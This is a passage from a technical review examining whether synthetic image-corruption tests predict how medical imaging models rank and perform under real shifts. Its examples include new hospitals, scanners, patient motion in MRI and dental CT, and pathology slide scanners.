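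The mismatch in rankings may be partly due to the strength of the corruptions, which raised the AURCs of those seven methods to between 54.3% and 57.2%, compared with 31.8% to 38.1% on the real batches. Severe corruption may cause different errors from a moderate change of batch, so milder corruption might have given a ranking closer to the one on the real batches. The table can't show whether it would have, because it averages over all intensities.

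For unseen skin lesion subtypes, the AURC rose from about 0.5% to nearly 50%. Confidence scores barely help at that level, because close to half of the predictions the system accepts are wrong, averaged over thresholds. The negative correlation is among methods that all failed, with AURCs between 45.5% and 51.1%. Tests at real new hospitals would have predicted the order of the methods no better than corruption tests did, since both ranked the nine methods identically. For lung nodules, where the manifestation shift was milder, the methods kept much the same order as under corruption.

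### The best method at one hospital

The high correlation for skin lesions applies to the average over two hospitals, where results differed widely. Bungert and colleagues report that the method of DeVries and Taylor outperformed all the others on images from Memorial Sloan Kettering but fell short on those from Barcelona. It ranked eighth of nine both on the corruption test and on the average over the two hospitals.

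That is enough to put an upper limit on the within-shift correlation at Memorial Sloan Kettering, although the main table doesn't give results by hospital. If a method that ranked eighth under corruption comes first there, ρ can be at most 0.44, even with all the others in the best possible order. If the hospital had relied on the corruption test, it would have rejected its best option, even though that test correlates perfectly with the average.

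Averaging over corruptions can mislead in the same way. On chest X-rays, dropout made results worse on darkened images at every intensity and better on brightened ones. The average hides this difference, which matters to a hospital whose images are darker than the training images. On lung nodules, one of the Deep Gamblers scores was best under brightness changes and on spiky nodules, but worst under noise and behind the others on nodules with low texture ratings.

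Bungert and colleagues also found that some malignant lesions at Memorial Sloan Kettering were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant ones in the training images. They resembled benign lesions, and the model misclassified some of them with high confidence. The benchmark classes this as an acquisition shift, but the lesions differed as well as the camera. In another example, artificially brightening a malignant lesion also made it look benign. Brightness changes may therefore happen to resemble part of the difference between hospitals, which could explain some of the agreement on skin images. This resemblance may not hold for other hospitals.

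### Detecting bad outlines

The comparison is weaker for segmentation. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, tested methods that flag poor outlines of organs and tumours. They also used AURC, with one minus the Dice overlap as the risk. No dataset had both kinds of shift. They applied synthetic corruptions only to small two-dimensional brain images, and trained the network for those images with mirroring as the only augmentation so that the corruptions would affect it. The real changes of scanner or institution were in the heart, prostate and Covid-19 lung images.

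The best method trains several networks and measures how much their outlines overlap, a score called pairwise Dice. When the networks disagree, the outline is suspect. A cheaper version gets its different outlines from dropout. The other four methods predict the Dice score with a separate network, compare the outline's shape with training outlines, measure how far the image's internal features lie from those of the training images, or average the uncertainty over all pixels. Their AURCs, in percent, were:

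| Method | Brain, corrupted | Kidney, no shift | Heart, new scanners | Covid-19, new sites | Prostate, new sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Dice, several networks | 7.6 | 8.4 | 11.8 | 24.0 | 23.0 |
| Pairwise Dice, dropout | 8.1 | 8.9 | 12.8 | 25.1 | 24.8 |
| Predicted Dice | 9.7 | 9.8 | 13.4 | 30.5 | 31.9 |
| Outline shape | 12.0 | 14.7 | 19.3 | 37.4 | 25.8 |
| Feature distance | 13.3 | 15.1 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 33.7 |
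| Average uncertainty | 15.1 | 16.1 | 14.8 | 36.5 | 27.3 |
| *ρ with corrupted brain images* | | *1.00* | *0.77* | *0.71* | *0.71* |

The correlations in the last row are also not from the paper. They are fairly high, but an ordinary test on another organ would have predicted the orders under real shifts equally well. The six methods rank in exactly the same order on the kidney images, which had no shift, as on the corrupted brain images. The agreement comes from the two pairwise Dice methods, which take the top two places on every dataset. Among the other four methods, the correlation with the order on the corrupted brain images is 0.2 for the heart and zero for both Covid-19 and the prostate.

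The test sets also mix shifted cases with some unshifted ones, and the prostate model was trained on only 26 cases. Corruption tests may still be useful for choosing a failure detector, but these results provide no evidence that they are.

Zenk and colleagues also found that the feature-distance method was the best on most datasets at detecting that an image came from a different source, but was not among the best at detecting bad outlines. The networks segmented many images from new scanners well and some from the training source poorly. So a network won't necessarily fail on corrupted images, such as those in MediMeta-C, just because they differ from its training images.

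### Questions about images

Visual question answering models take an image and a written question, such as whether a scan shows an enlarged heart, and answer in words. *SURE-VQA* (Kahl, Erkan and colleagues, 2024) compared image corruption with other shifts in one such model, LLaVA-Med. None of these shifts was a change of hospital. For the modality shift, they fine-tuned the model on CT and MRI and tested it on X-rays, which is a far bigger change than a new scanner. For the question-type shift, they left questions about organ size out of fine-tuning, then tested the model on them.

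Their measure, relative robustness, is the score under the shift divided by the in-distribution score. A model that falls from 80% to 60% has a relative robustness of 75%. For the synthetic test they applied blur, noise or brightness changes, alone or combined, to the in-distribution test images at three strengths. Closed questions list the possible answers and open ones don't. Another language model graded the answers. Relative robustness, in percent, was:

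| Test | Modality split, closed | Modality split, open | Question-type split, closed | Question-type split, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low corruption | 98 | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| Medium corruption | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 |
| High corruption | 87 | 88 | 87 | 92 |
| Actual shift | 75 | 79 | 61 | 97 |

On closed questions about size, the model kept 61% of its score under the actual shift, compared with 96% under the mildest corruption and 87% under the strongest. On open questions about size, however, it kept 97% under the actual shift, more than under medium or high corruption. Kahl and colleagues attribute this to similar questions in the training data, which gave the model enough context to generalise. When they held out MRI images and questions about position instead, open questions became less robust than closed ones.

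The test set for the question-type shift has only 56 questions. Published scores from single runs differ in steps of 1/17, which implies that only 17 of the questions were closed-ended, so one more correct answer would raise accuracy by 6 points. On these closed-ended questions, the fine-tuned model scored 53%, against 55% for a model fine-tuned in the same way but without the images, so it was apparently no longer benefiting from the images. Corrupting the images cannot reproduce this failure, because the shift was in the questions.

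The underestimate is more informative for the modality shift, since that shift at least changes the images. It still doesn't show how much corruption tests would underestimate the effect of a new CT scanner, because a model fine-tuned without any X-rays faces a bigger change when tested on them than a difference in noise or contrast.

### The order of fine-tuning methods

Kahl and colleagues fine-tuned their models in four ways: retraining all the weights, LoRA, prompt tuning (which trains only an added input) and (IA)³ (which trains a small set of scaling factors). They ran the corruption test only on the model tuned with (IA)³, so we can't tell whether the four methods would rank in the same order under corruption as under the other shifts.

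The ranking of methods changed even among the other shifts alone. With LLaVA-Med, LoRA had the lowest relative robustness on closed questions under both the modality and the question-type shift, at 51% and 45%. With the general-purpose model LLaVA, it ranked second on X-rays, at 77%, and first on questions about size, at 80%. Kahl and colleagues conclude that no method was consistently the most robust, and that the type of shift generally mattered more than the method. A single ranking from a corruption test could not match all of these rankings.

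Relative robustness, like the loss of average precision, can rank a less accurate model higher. The fully retrained LLaVA-Med had the highest relative robustness on X-rays, 84%, because its accuracy on closed questions started at only 57% and fell to 48%. The (IA)³ model's accuracy fell further, from 85% to 64%, but it still answered far more questions correctly.

Some of the shifts improved the scores. On closed questions about chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the accuracy of the (IA)³ model tuned on patients over 60 rose from 58% to 74% when the patients were under 40. Moving from white patients to those of other ethnicities raised accuracy from 61% to 70%. Easier wording probably doesn't explain these gains, because the version tuned without images fell from 60% to 34% with the change in age and from 55% to 42% with the change in ethnicity. Younger patients may have clearer X-rays with fewer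 findings. Kahl and colleagues warn that overall accuracy on this dataset was too low for practical use, so the gains might not occur in a better model. They did not test corruption on these X-rays, but on the CT, MRI and X-ray images where they did, it lowered the average score at every strength.

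## Simulated and real artifacts in MRI and CT

Blur or added noise can imitate only part of what changes between hospitals. A synthetic test of a single artifact should more easily predict how a model handles that artifact in real scans. Head motion in MRI is a good candidate for such a test because patients often move, the main effect on the image follows from known physics, and volunteers can move on request.

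### Simulating a moving head

An MRI scanner measures an image's spatial frequencies line by line, and a computer turns these measurements, called k-space, into a picture with an inverse Fourier transform. If the patient moves partway through, some lines come from one head position and some from another, and the picture shows blur, ringing or ghosts.

To simulate this, a program starts from a motion-free image $x$. For each time $t$ it rotates the image ($R_t$), shifts it ($T_t$), takes the Fourier transform ($\mathcal F$) and keeps only the lines that the scanner would have measured at that moment ($M_t$). The corrupted measurements are the sum

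$$y=\sum_{t} M_t\,\mathcal F\,T_t R_t\,x .$$

Correction methods work backwards from $y$. Many of them estimate the movements and then rebuild the image as if the head had stayed still.

### Similar severity, different results

*Reliable Evaluation of MRI Motion Correction* (Wang, Klug and colleagues, 2025) tested whether correction works as well on real motion as on simulated motion. Its dataset, PMoC3D, contains brain scans of eight healthy volunteers, each scanned once while lying still and three times while moving. The volunteers turned their heads, nodded or lowered their chins on instruction, up to three times per scan. The still scan serves as the reference for judging the corrected ones.

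For the synthetic test, Wang and colleagues added simulated motion to motion-free brain scans from another dataset, Calgary-Campinas. They imitated the volunteers' movements and the order in which the scanner had measured k-space. In the severe setting, the simulated head made three movements of up to 15°, plus smaller random shifts and rotations.

They then picked eight scans with severe real motion and eight with simulated motion that looked about equally bad. They corrected all 16 with MotionTTT, which uses a neural network trained on motion-free scans to estimate the movements. One person compared each real result with each simulated one, without knowing which was which. The real scan clearly had more artifact left in 48 of the 64 pairs (75%), and the two were similar in the other 16.

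These 64 comparisons involve only 16 scans, so they are not independent. For example, all 16 "similar" verdicts could have come from two of the real scans. A rank test that compares eight scans with eight, counting "similar" as half a win, gives p ≈ 0.01. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but one person made all the judgments.

Before correction, the simulated scans looked at least as bad as the real ones. In the paper's appendix examples, simulated motion often hides the anatomy entirely, while the real scans still show some of it. Yet MotionTTT removed nearly all of the simulated artifact and left visible ringing in the real scans. How bad an image looks is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to correct. This is also a reason for caution about benchmarks such as *MedFM-Robust*, which set severity levels by how closely the corrupted image resembles the original.

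Part of the gap may come from the choice of scans. MotionTTT's network was trained on Calgary-Campinas, so the simulated test used images from the same collection as the training data, while the real test used images from a different one. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because alternating optimization, an older method with no trained network, also did much better on simulated motion than on real motion in an example that Wang and colleagues call representative. Simulating motion on the volunteers' own still scans would have been a cleaner test, but simulation needs complete k-space data, and the PMoC3D scans contain only about a fifth of the lines.

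### What the simulation leaves out

The formula above treats the head as a rigid object that changes position and nothing else. Wang and colleagues name three effects that it omits:

- The brain pulsates, so it changes shape as well as position.
- Head movement disturbs the scanner's magnetic field.
- The signal from a piece of tissue depends on the radio pulses it has already received, and movement changes that history.

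Their simulation also moved the head only between "shots", the 1.35-second bursts in which the scanner measures about 204 lines. This exactly matched the assumption of MotionTTT and alternating optimization, which estimate one head position per shot, but a volunteer can move during a shot. MotionTTT has an optional step that estimates several positions within such a shot. On PMoC3D, though, this step recovered only 1–5% of the lines and made no visible difference compared with discarding the affected shots, so tracking the head more finely would probably not have closed the gap.

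A simulation can include the magnetic field. Eichhorn, Hammernik and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Aware Motion Simulation for T2\*-Weighted Brain MRI*, did this for a type of scan that is especially sensitive to it. They multiplied the moved image by a phase term:

$$y=\sum_{t} M_t\,\mathcal F\,e^{-2\pi i\,\omega_t T_E}\,T_t R_t\,x ,$$

where $\omega_t$ is the field disturbance in hertz at each point and $T_E$ is the echo time, the delay between the radio pulse and the measurement. They used disturbances of up to 5 Hz. At their first echo, 5 milliseconds after the pulse, 5 Hz shifts the phase by 360° × 5 × 0.005 = 9°. At the twelfth, after 60 milliseconds, the shift is 108°. In the example they show, blur and wave-like patterns grow worse at later echoes both in a real moving scan and in the simulation with field changes. That is a visual comparison of one case, and Eichhorn and colleagues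 left a proper evaluation on real motion for later.

The PMoC3D scans used an echo time of 3 milliseconds, so a 5 Hz field disturbance shifts the phase by only about 5°. Field disturbances may therefore have contributed little to the artifact left in those scans, unless the volunteers' larger movements disturbed the field far more. No experiment has separated the omitted effects, so it is unclear which of them would most improve a simulation of PMoC3D if included.

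### Whether the correction methods keep their order

Wang and colleagues conclude that simulated motion exaggerates how well methods work but can still be useful for relative comparisons. Their results don't test whether methods rank in the same order on simulated and real motion. They ran MotionTTT, alternating optimization and stacked U-nets (a network that predicts the corrected image directly), but neither the main text nor the appendix ranks all three on both kinds of motion, and the 64 blind comparisons cover only MotionTTT.

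The paper does contain some indirect support. Wang and colleagues trained a similarity score, MoMRISim, to measure how close a corrected image is to its reference, using only simulated motion of known severity. On real scans with moderate or severe motion, its ranking of the corrected images had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with a human judge's. Simulated motion must therefore look enough like real motion to train a network to recognize which images are worse. But this correlation pools scans as well as correction methods, and some volunteers moved much more than others, so it could be high even if the score was often wrong about which method did best on a given scan.

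The ranking on real scans also depends on the score used. Stacked U-nets tend to smooth away anatomical detail along with the artifact. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate images without a reference, it gave a nearly perfect score to a stacked U-nets image that had lost a lot of detail. Comparing the rankings on simulated and real scans would require the same score for both, and it would have to penalise lost detail.

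When real scans are used to test correction of mild motion, the reference scan can itself contain artifacts. One volunteer's "still" scan, which served as the reference, had faint ringing, and MotionTTT's correction of a slightly moving scan looked cleaner in places. A score that measures distance from the reference would count these differences as errors. Wang and colleagues think simulation may be the more meaningful test in such cases, because the correct image is known exactly.

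### Five networks on moving skulls

A study of dental CT does allow a comparison of rankings. In cone-beam CT, an X-ray source circles the head for several seconds, and patients often move. In *Motion Artifacts Detection in Short-scan Dental CBCT Reconstructions*, Asraf Ali, Fusiello and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect the resulting artifacts, so that a clinic could rebuild the image from a motion-free part of the scan. They used three phantoms, made of real skulls covered in resin.

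The networks were trained on simulated motion in two of the phantoms. The simulated test used the third phantom, which has metal crowns and fillings. It covered ten kinds of movement in 200 partial scans. For the real test, Asraf Ali and colleagues moved a phantom during three scans, rotating it roughly sideways, and reconstructed four partial scans from each. Performance is the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure close to average precision. "Slices" are single cross-sections, and the "volume" result averages a network's predictions over 300 of them.

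| Network | Slices, simulated | Slices, real | Volume, simulated | Volume, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.856 | 0.906 | 0.950 | 1.000 |
| DenseNet | 0.828 | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.833 |
| ResNet | 0.874 | 0.876 | 0.947 | 0.833 |
| EfficientNet | 0.834 | 0.908 | 0.896 | 1.000 |
| EfficientNet V2 | 0.830 | 0.936 | 0.955 | 1.000 |

On slices, the model rankings on simulated and real motion have a rank correlation of zero. From simulated to real motion, ResNet falls from first to fourth and EfficientNet V2 rises from fourth to first. The simulated test covers ten kinds of movement and the real one only sideways rotation, but restricting the simulated test to sideways rotation lowers ρ to −0.40, with EfficientNet V2 last on simulated motion. This suggests that the difference in movements covered doesn't explain the mismatch.

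The volume results matter more in practice, and the simulated and real scores agree better on them (ρ = 0.58). A developer choosing by the simulated test would take EfficientNet V2, which is also among the three networks with perfect real scores. However, twelve volumes are too few to tell these five networks apart. Each real score averages three scans of four volumes each, so a single misranked volume in one or two scans can lower it from 1.000 to 0.833. DenseNet and ResNet have identical volume scores on all three scans.

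All five networks scored higher on the real slices than on the simulated ones, although ResNet's gain was only 0.002. On PMoC3D, by contrast, simulation overestimated performance. The higher scores don't show that real motion is easier to detect, because the score depends on the share of images with artifacts, which the paper doesn't give for the real test. Asraf Ali and colleagues also don't state which phantom they moved, and one without metal would probably have made the test easier.

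A skull in resin is also an easy test of a motion simulation because it is rigid and can only shift and rotate, as the simulation assumes. Asraf Ali and colleagues point out that their simulated X-ray projections still contain much less noise from scattering and other physical effects than acquired ones. Their networks worked despite this difference, which is decent evidence that training a detector on simulated motion can work, at least for phantoms.

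### Training on simulated and real motion

Removing an artifact requires more from the training data than detecting one, because the network must learn what the image would have looked like without the artifact. If simulated motion were a full substitute for real motion, a network trained on it should remove real artifacts as well as one trained on real motion. *Removing Motion Artifact in MRI by Using a Perceptual Loss* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real training data with the same type of network, on brain scans from three hospitals in China. All the training scans came from Changhai Hospital in Shanghai. Each real pair consists of a scan spoiled by motion and a repeat scan taken within 30 minutes.

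The table gives results for four test sets. SSIM is the structural similarity between the corrected image and the repeat scan, and PSNR measures their pixel-by-pixel agreement. LPIPS measures how much the two images' features differ when computed by a neural network, so lower is better. For the two test sets without repeat scans, the table gives the contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR).

| Test set | Measure | Uncorrected | Trained on simulated motion | Trained on real motion |
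|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changhai, paired | SSIM | 0.562 | 0.569 | 0.589 |
| Changhai, paired | PSNR | 18.71 | 18.61 | 19.77 |
| Changhai, paired | LPIPS | 0.266 | 0.275 | 0.217 |
| 411 Hospital, paired | SSIM | 0.620 | 0.624 | 0.642 |
| 411 Hospital, paired | PSNR | 20.97 | 21.37 | 20.86 |
| 411 Hospital, paired | LPIPS | 0.233 | 0.245 | 0.195 |
| Changhai, unpaired | CNR | 33.04 | 37.34 | 38.70 |
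| Putian, unpaired | CNR | 52.02 | 53.68 | 54.54 |

Training on real motion gave better results than training on simulated motion in seven of the eight rows. The exception is PSNR at 411 Hospital, where the network trained on real motion did slightly worse than no correction. Training on simulated motion also gave a higher signal-to-noise ratio on the unpaired Changhai scans, 27.9 against 26.2. By LPIPS, however, the network trained on simulated motion made the images worse at both hospitals with repeat scans.

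The advantage of real training is more convincing because it carried over to other hospitals and to scanners from another manufacturer. Real training also used less data, 176 pairs against 784 simulated ones, if each network used its whole share of the main training set. When Guo and colleagues trained the same network on both kinds together, they found no clear gain over real motion alone. SSIM was higher (0.613 at Changhai and 0.663 at 411 Hospital), but LPIPS and PSNR were worse at both hospitals.

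But the simulation was crude. Guo and colleagues added random phase noise to k-space and left out some of the measurements, instead of simulating head movement with the formula above. A network trained on the more careful simulations of Wang or Eichhorn and colleagues might have done better. The network trained on real pairs may also have learned how any two scans of the same person differ, which would improve its scores on the paired tests because their references are repeat scans too. The CNR results don't have this problem, and they show a smaller advantage for training on real pairs.

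### Corrupted scans and scans from elsewhere

MRI benchmarks also simulate artifacts other than motion. Boone, Biparva and colleagues (2022) created *ROOD-MRI*, a benchmark for testing segmentation networks on corrupted and unfamiliar scans. They did so because signal-to-noise ratio, contrast, resolution and artifacts can all vary from site to site, according to the abstract of the 2023 journal version. Vaish, Meister and colleagues (2025) followed the *ROOD-MRI* approach in *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations* and also tested every network on scans from other sources.

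The study applied 14 changes, including ghosting, random motion, distorted brightness across the image and radio-frequency spikes, each at five severity levels. It relied on experienced MRI technicians to set the levels, as *ROOD-MRI* had, because there was a lack of quantitative studies on how severe such variations are in medical images. The levels therefore reflect expert judgement rather than measured differences between scanners.

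Vaish and colleagues kept the segmentation system (nnU-Net) fixed and varied the augmentation of the training images. The baseline already included rotation, blur, noise and contrast changes. To this they added three methods, alone or combined. MixUp blends two training scans and their outlines, CutMix replaces a patch of one scan with a patch of another, and Auxiliary Fourier Augmentation (AFA) adds a random wave pattern. None of them imitates a particular MRI artifact. The networks outlined parts of the heart, the prostate and the hippocampus, a structure in the brain. Their average Dice overlaps, in percent, were:

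| Augmentation | Heart, corrupted | Heart, external | Prostate, corrupted | Prostate, external | Brain, corrupted | Brain, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.1 | 87.0 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 78.0 |
| + MixUp | 84.2 | 88.0 | 75.8 | 73.7 | 82.4 | 79.2 |
| + CutMix | 79.9 | 88.3 | 71.8 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| + AFA | 85.0 | 87.4 | 76.0 | 71.8 | 80.3 | 79.0 |
| + MixUp and AFA | 86.2 | 88.0 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 83.0 | 79.0 |
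| + all three | 86.2 | 88.0 | 77.5 | 77.1 | 81.7 | 79.2 |

CutMix alone gave the best results on all three external datasets, but on corrupted scans it came last for the heart and prostate and second to last for the brain. The rank correlation between corrupted and external results, calculated from the table, is −0.09 for the heart, −0.03 for the prostate and 0.15 for the brain.

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from CutMix. Without it, the correlations are 0.69, 0.70 and 0.53. Every other addition to the baseline improved both corrupted and external Dice on all three organs. Someone using the corruption test to choose additions would have been right to add MixUp or AFA each time, but would have rejected CutMix, which improved external results the most. On the prostate, CutMix raised external Dice by 6.7 points while lowering corrupted Dice by 1.2.

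For the prostate, the ordinary test set would have been the better guide to performance on external scans. The six networks ranked in exactly the same order by Dice score on unaltered scans from the training source as they did on the external scans. For the heart, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.52. For the brain it is −0.13, but the six scores on unaltered brain scans differ by only 0.2 points, too little to rank the networks.

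Vaish and colleagues suggest that CutMix teaches a network better local and global features of the anatomy but doesn't produce the varied images that make a network resistant to corruption. This would fit the prostate result. They attribute much of the difficulty with prostates to how widely they vary between patients, and none of the 14 corruptions simulates a different patient's anatomy. They describe the CutMix experiments as preliminary. The prostate dataset's own test set, which also supplied the corrupted scans, has only 19 patients.

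The size of the loss was no easier to predict than the order. With baseline augmentation, corruption lowered Dice by 12.4 points for the heart, 9.5 for the prostate and 12.2 for the brain. On external scans, the same networks scored 5.5, 12.0 and 12.1 points lower than on scans from their training source. Most of the heart's 5.5 points probably reflect harder scans or different outlining, because even the best published network trained on the external heart collection reached only 88.2%. For the prostate, the equivalent network reached 82.6%, about what the baseline scored on its own source, so nearly all of the 12 points came from training on one source and testing on another.

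## Pathology slides: corruption benchmarks and the same tissue on several scanners

When researchers test a model on scans from another source, the patients usually change along with the scanner. In pathology, a technician can run the same glass slide of stained tissue through several scanners. The tissue and the diagnosis stay the same, so differences in a model's output must come from the scanning or from small errors in aligning the images.

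Tests on such paired scans are fairly recent. An earlier corruption benchmark for pathology instead came with a test on real images from hospitals that were not in the models' training data.

### Nine corruptions and more than six unseen hospitals

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) applied nine corruptions at five severity levels to the validation images of two datasets, PatchCamelyon and LocalTCT. The corruptions were JPEG compression, pixelation, two kinds of blur, changes in brightness, saturation and hue, pen marks, and air bubbles under the glass. PatchCamelyon contains small patches of lymph node, some with cancer that has spread there. LocalTCT contains cells from cervical screening in six categories, and its test images come from more than six hospitals that supplied no training or validation images.

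Zhang and colleagues tested ten convolutional networks on both datasets and three transformers on LocalTCT only. These are the error rates, in percent, for eight of the 13:

| Model | PatchCamelyon, clean | PatchCamelyon, corrupted | LocalTCT, clean | LocalTCT, corrupted | LocalTCT, corrupted ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 14.94 | 26.87 | 16.06 | 30.64 | 1.91 |
| VGG16 | 10.34 | 23.16 | 13.51 | 30.24 | 2.24 |
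| ResNet-34 | 11.22 | 23.60 | 12.92 | 28.38 | 2.20 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.54 | 28.84 | 12.96 | 31.61 | 2.44 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.68 | 26.60 | 12.81 | 30.24 | 2.36 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 10.39 | 24.89 | 12.56 | 26.36 | 2.10 |
| ViT | – | – | 15.30 | 30.91 | 2.02 |
| DeiT | – | – | 13.85 | 27.81 | 2.01 |

Corruption roughly doubled the error rates. AlexNet had the lowest ratio of corrupted to clean error on both datasets, but only because its clean error was the highest. A high clean error also lowers ViT's ratio. ViT's error on corrupted LocalTCT images was the third highest of the 13 models, although Zhang and colleagues take the transformers' low ratios as a sign of robustness. In MedMNIST-C, by contrast, ViT-B/16 was the most robust model. ResNet-50 did badly in both benchmarks.

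Some of the corrupted images were probably too damaged to classify. Experts looked at 135 corrupted images from each dataset and judged 127 from PatchCamelyon and 130 from LocalTCT likely to occur in practice. They could correctly recognise 118 of the 135 PatchCamelyon images and 127 of the 135 LocalTCT images, so up to 13% of the PatchCamelyon sample may have lost the information that its label depends on.

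Zhang and colleagues then compared each network's validation error with its error on the test set:

| Test set | Correlation with clean validation error | Correlation with corrupted validation error |
|---|---|---|
| LocalTCT, unseen hospitals | −0.02 | 0.45 |
| PatchCamelyon | 0.37 | 0.51 |

(The paper's introduction assigns −0.02 and 0.45 to PatchCamelyon, which contradicts its results section and its figure.)

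The LocalTCT result favours corruption testing. Clean validation error did not predict which networks would do better at the new hospitals, whereas on ImageNet clean accuracy had predicted the new results almost perfectly. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.45 means the corruption score ranks about 65% of pairs of networks correctly.

However, each correlation uses only 30 points, probably ten architectures with three random seeds each. Treating them as 30 independent networks gives a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.70 around the 0.45. If the three seeds of an architecture behave alike, the sample is effectively ten networks and the interval widens to −0.25 to 0.84. This was also a weak test of clean validation error as a predictor, because nine of the ten convolutional networks were within 2 points of each other on LocalTCT. The test pools all the unseen hospitals,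 so it doesn't give the within-shift ranking at any one of them.

### One slide on five scanners

Moving to a new hospital changes the patients and staining as well as the scanner. To isolate the scanner's effect, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *SCORPION*, scanned 48 slides on five scanners, aligned the images and cropped ten regions per slide. This gave 480 tissue regions with five images each.

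Comparing images of the same tissue reveals scanner differences that are hidden when all the images are pooled. When Ryu and colleagues plotted the colour statistics of all the images together, the five scanners largely overlapped, because tissue varies so much from one region to the next. Most of the scanners separated clearly when the team instead measured how far each image was from the reference scanner's image of the same region.

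Their consistency test needs no correct outlines. A network outlines cancer and the surrounding tissue on every image, and the Dice score compares its outlines of the same region on two scanners. Five scanners give ten pairs, for which Ryu and colleagues report the average and the minimum. They trained one architecture in seven ways, on a separate dataset from two of the five scanners:

| Training | Consistency, average pair (%) | Consistency, worst pair (%) | Dice on the ordinary test set (%) |
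|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.9 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Random colour changes | 86.8 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| Random colour changes + SimCons | 89.6 | 83.9 | 81.3 |
| Stain changes | 88.5 | 81.9 | 80.6 |
| Stain changes + SimCons | 90.2 | 84.9 | 81.8 |
| Style borrowed from other images | 88.1 | 82.0 | 80.3 |
| Style borrowed from other images + SimCons | 90.3 | 85.4 | 82.1 |

SimCons adds a training penalty when the model outlines an image and its recoloured copy differently. The baseline had already been trained with Gaussian blur and noise, but its outlines on the worst pair of scanners overlapped by only 76%. Training with synthetic colour changes did help on real scanners. In Islam and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments, similar training had barely changed AUC at a second hospital. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the consistency score responds to any change in the outlines,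 while AUC is unaffected by a uniform change in scores.

Ryu and colleagues did not score the seven networks on corrupted images. Scores on the ordinary test set, which came from the training scanners, put the networks in almost the same order as average consistency did (ρ = 0.96, calculated from the table). For validation-set scores, the correlation with average consistency was only 0.52, so the close match on the test set may be partly luck.

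A network can also be consistent across scanners but wrong, for example if it outlines nothing on slides from any of them. When Ryu and colleagues gave the SimCons penalty too much weight, consistency kept rising while accuracy fell, which they attribute to trivial predictions of this kind.

### Five foundation models and one mutation

Many pathology systems now start from a foundation model, a large network that turns an image of a patch of tissue into a list of numbers, called features or an embedding. Developers usually leave this network unchanged and train a small classifier on its output. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) tested five such models on 323 lung cancer specimens, each scanned on six devices. The classifier predicted whether the tumour carried a mutation in the EGFR gene.

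For each specimen $m$, they took the mean $\mu_m$ and standard deviation $\sigma_m$ of the classifier's raw scores across scanners, then averaged the ratio over $M$ specimens to get a coefficient of variation:

$$\mathrm{CoV}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\sigma_m}{|\mu_m|}.$$

Lower values mean better agreement between scanners. Carloni and colleagues also introduced ScanGen, a training loss that pulls together the features of one specimen on different scanners and pushes apart those of different specimens on the same scanner. On the 224 specimens held out for testing, they obtained:

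| Model | AUC | CoV across scanners | AUC with ScanGen | CoV with ScanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.821 | 0.324 | 0.835 | 0.215 |
| Phikon | 0.738 | 0.389 | 0.768 | 0.121 |
| UNI | 0.733 | 0.401 | 0.744 | 0.318 |
| Virchow | 0.744 | 0.443 | 0.758 | 0.206 |
| GigaPath | 0.736 | 0.450 | 0.770 | 0.414 |

ScanGen reduced the variation for every model, by 69% for Phikon but only 8% for GigaPath, and AUC rose each time. Training on more varied scanners helped more. Three scanner types were enough to improve agreement across all six by 27%, while the worst combinations often included two similar scanners, both made by Leica.

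The CoV can exaggerate scanner differences when raw scores are close to zero. Suppose two scanners give one specimen scores of 2.0 and 2.4 and another specimen scores of 0.1 and 0.5. The gap is the same, but the CoV is 0.09 for the first specimen and 0.67 for the second. A model can therefore look sensitive to scanners because many of its predictions are uncertain, with scores near zero. That uncertainty matters clinically, but it isn't a larger scanner effect.

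The CoV also depends on the classifier. With H-Optimus-0 features and no ScanGen, four classifiers that combine the patches in different ways gave CoVs from 0.251 to 0.338. The range across the five foundation models was only somewhat wider, so encoders ranked with one classifier might rank differently with another.

### How strongly the features encode the hospital

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, looked at the features directly. They took 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and found the 50 patches whose features were most similar to those of each one. Their robustness index divides the number of these neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre:

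$$R=\frac{\sum_i b_i}{\sum_i h_i},$$

where $b_i$ is how many of patch $i$'s 50 neighbours share its cancer type and $h_i$ is how many share its centre. If 30 of a typical patch's neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its centre, the index is 0.75.

Of ten foundation models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A simple classifier predicted the centre from the features with 93% to 99% accuracy, and the cancer type with at most 83%. De Jong and colleagues do not say that they kept patches from the same slide together when they split the data, so some of the accuracy for the centre may come from recognising the slide.

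The hospital's signature also contributed to errors. By chance, 20% of the nearest neighbours that led to a wrong cancer type would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest of these neighbours did. De Jong and colleagues did not hold out a centre, so they could not measure how much accuracy a model loses at a new one.

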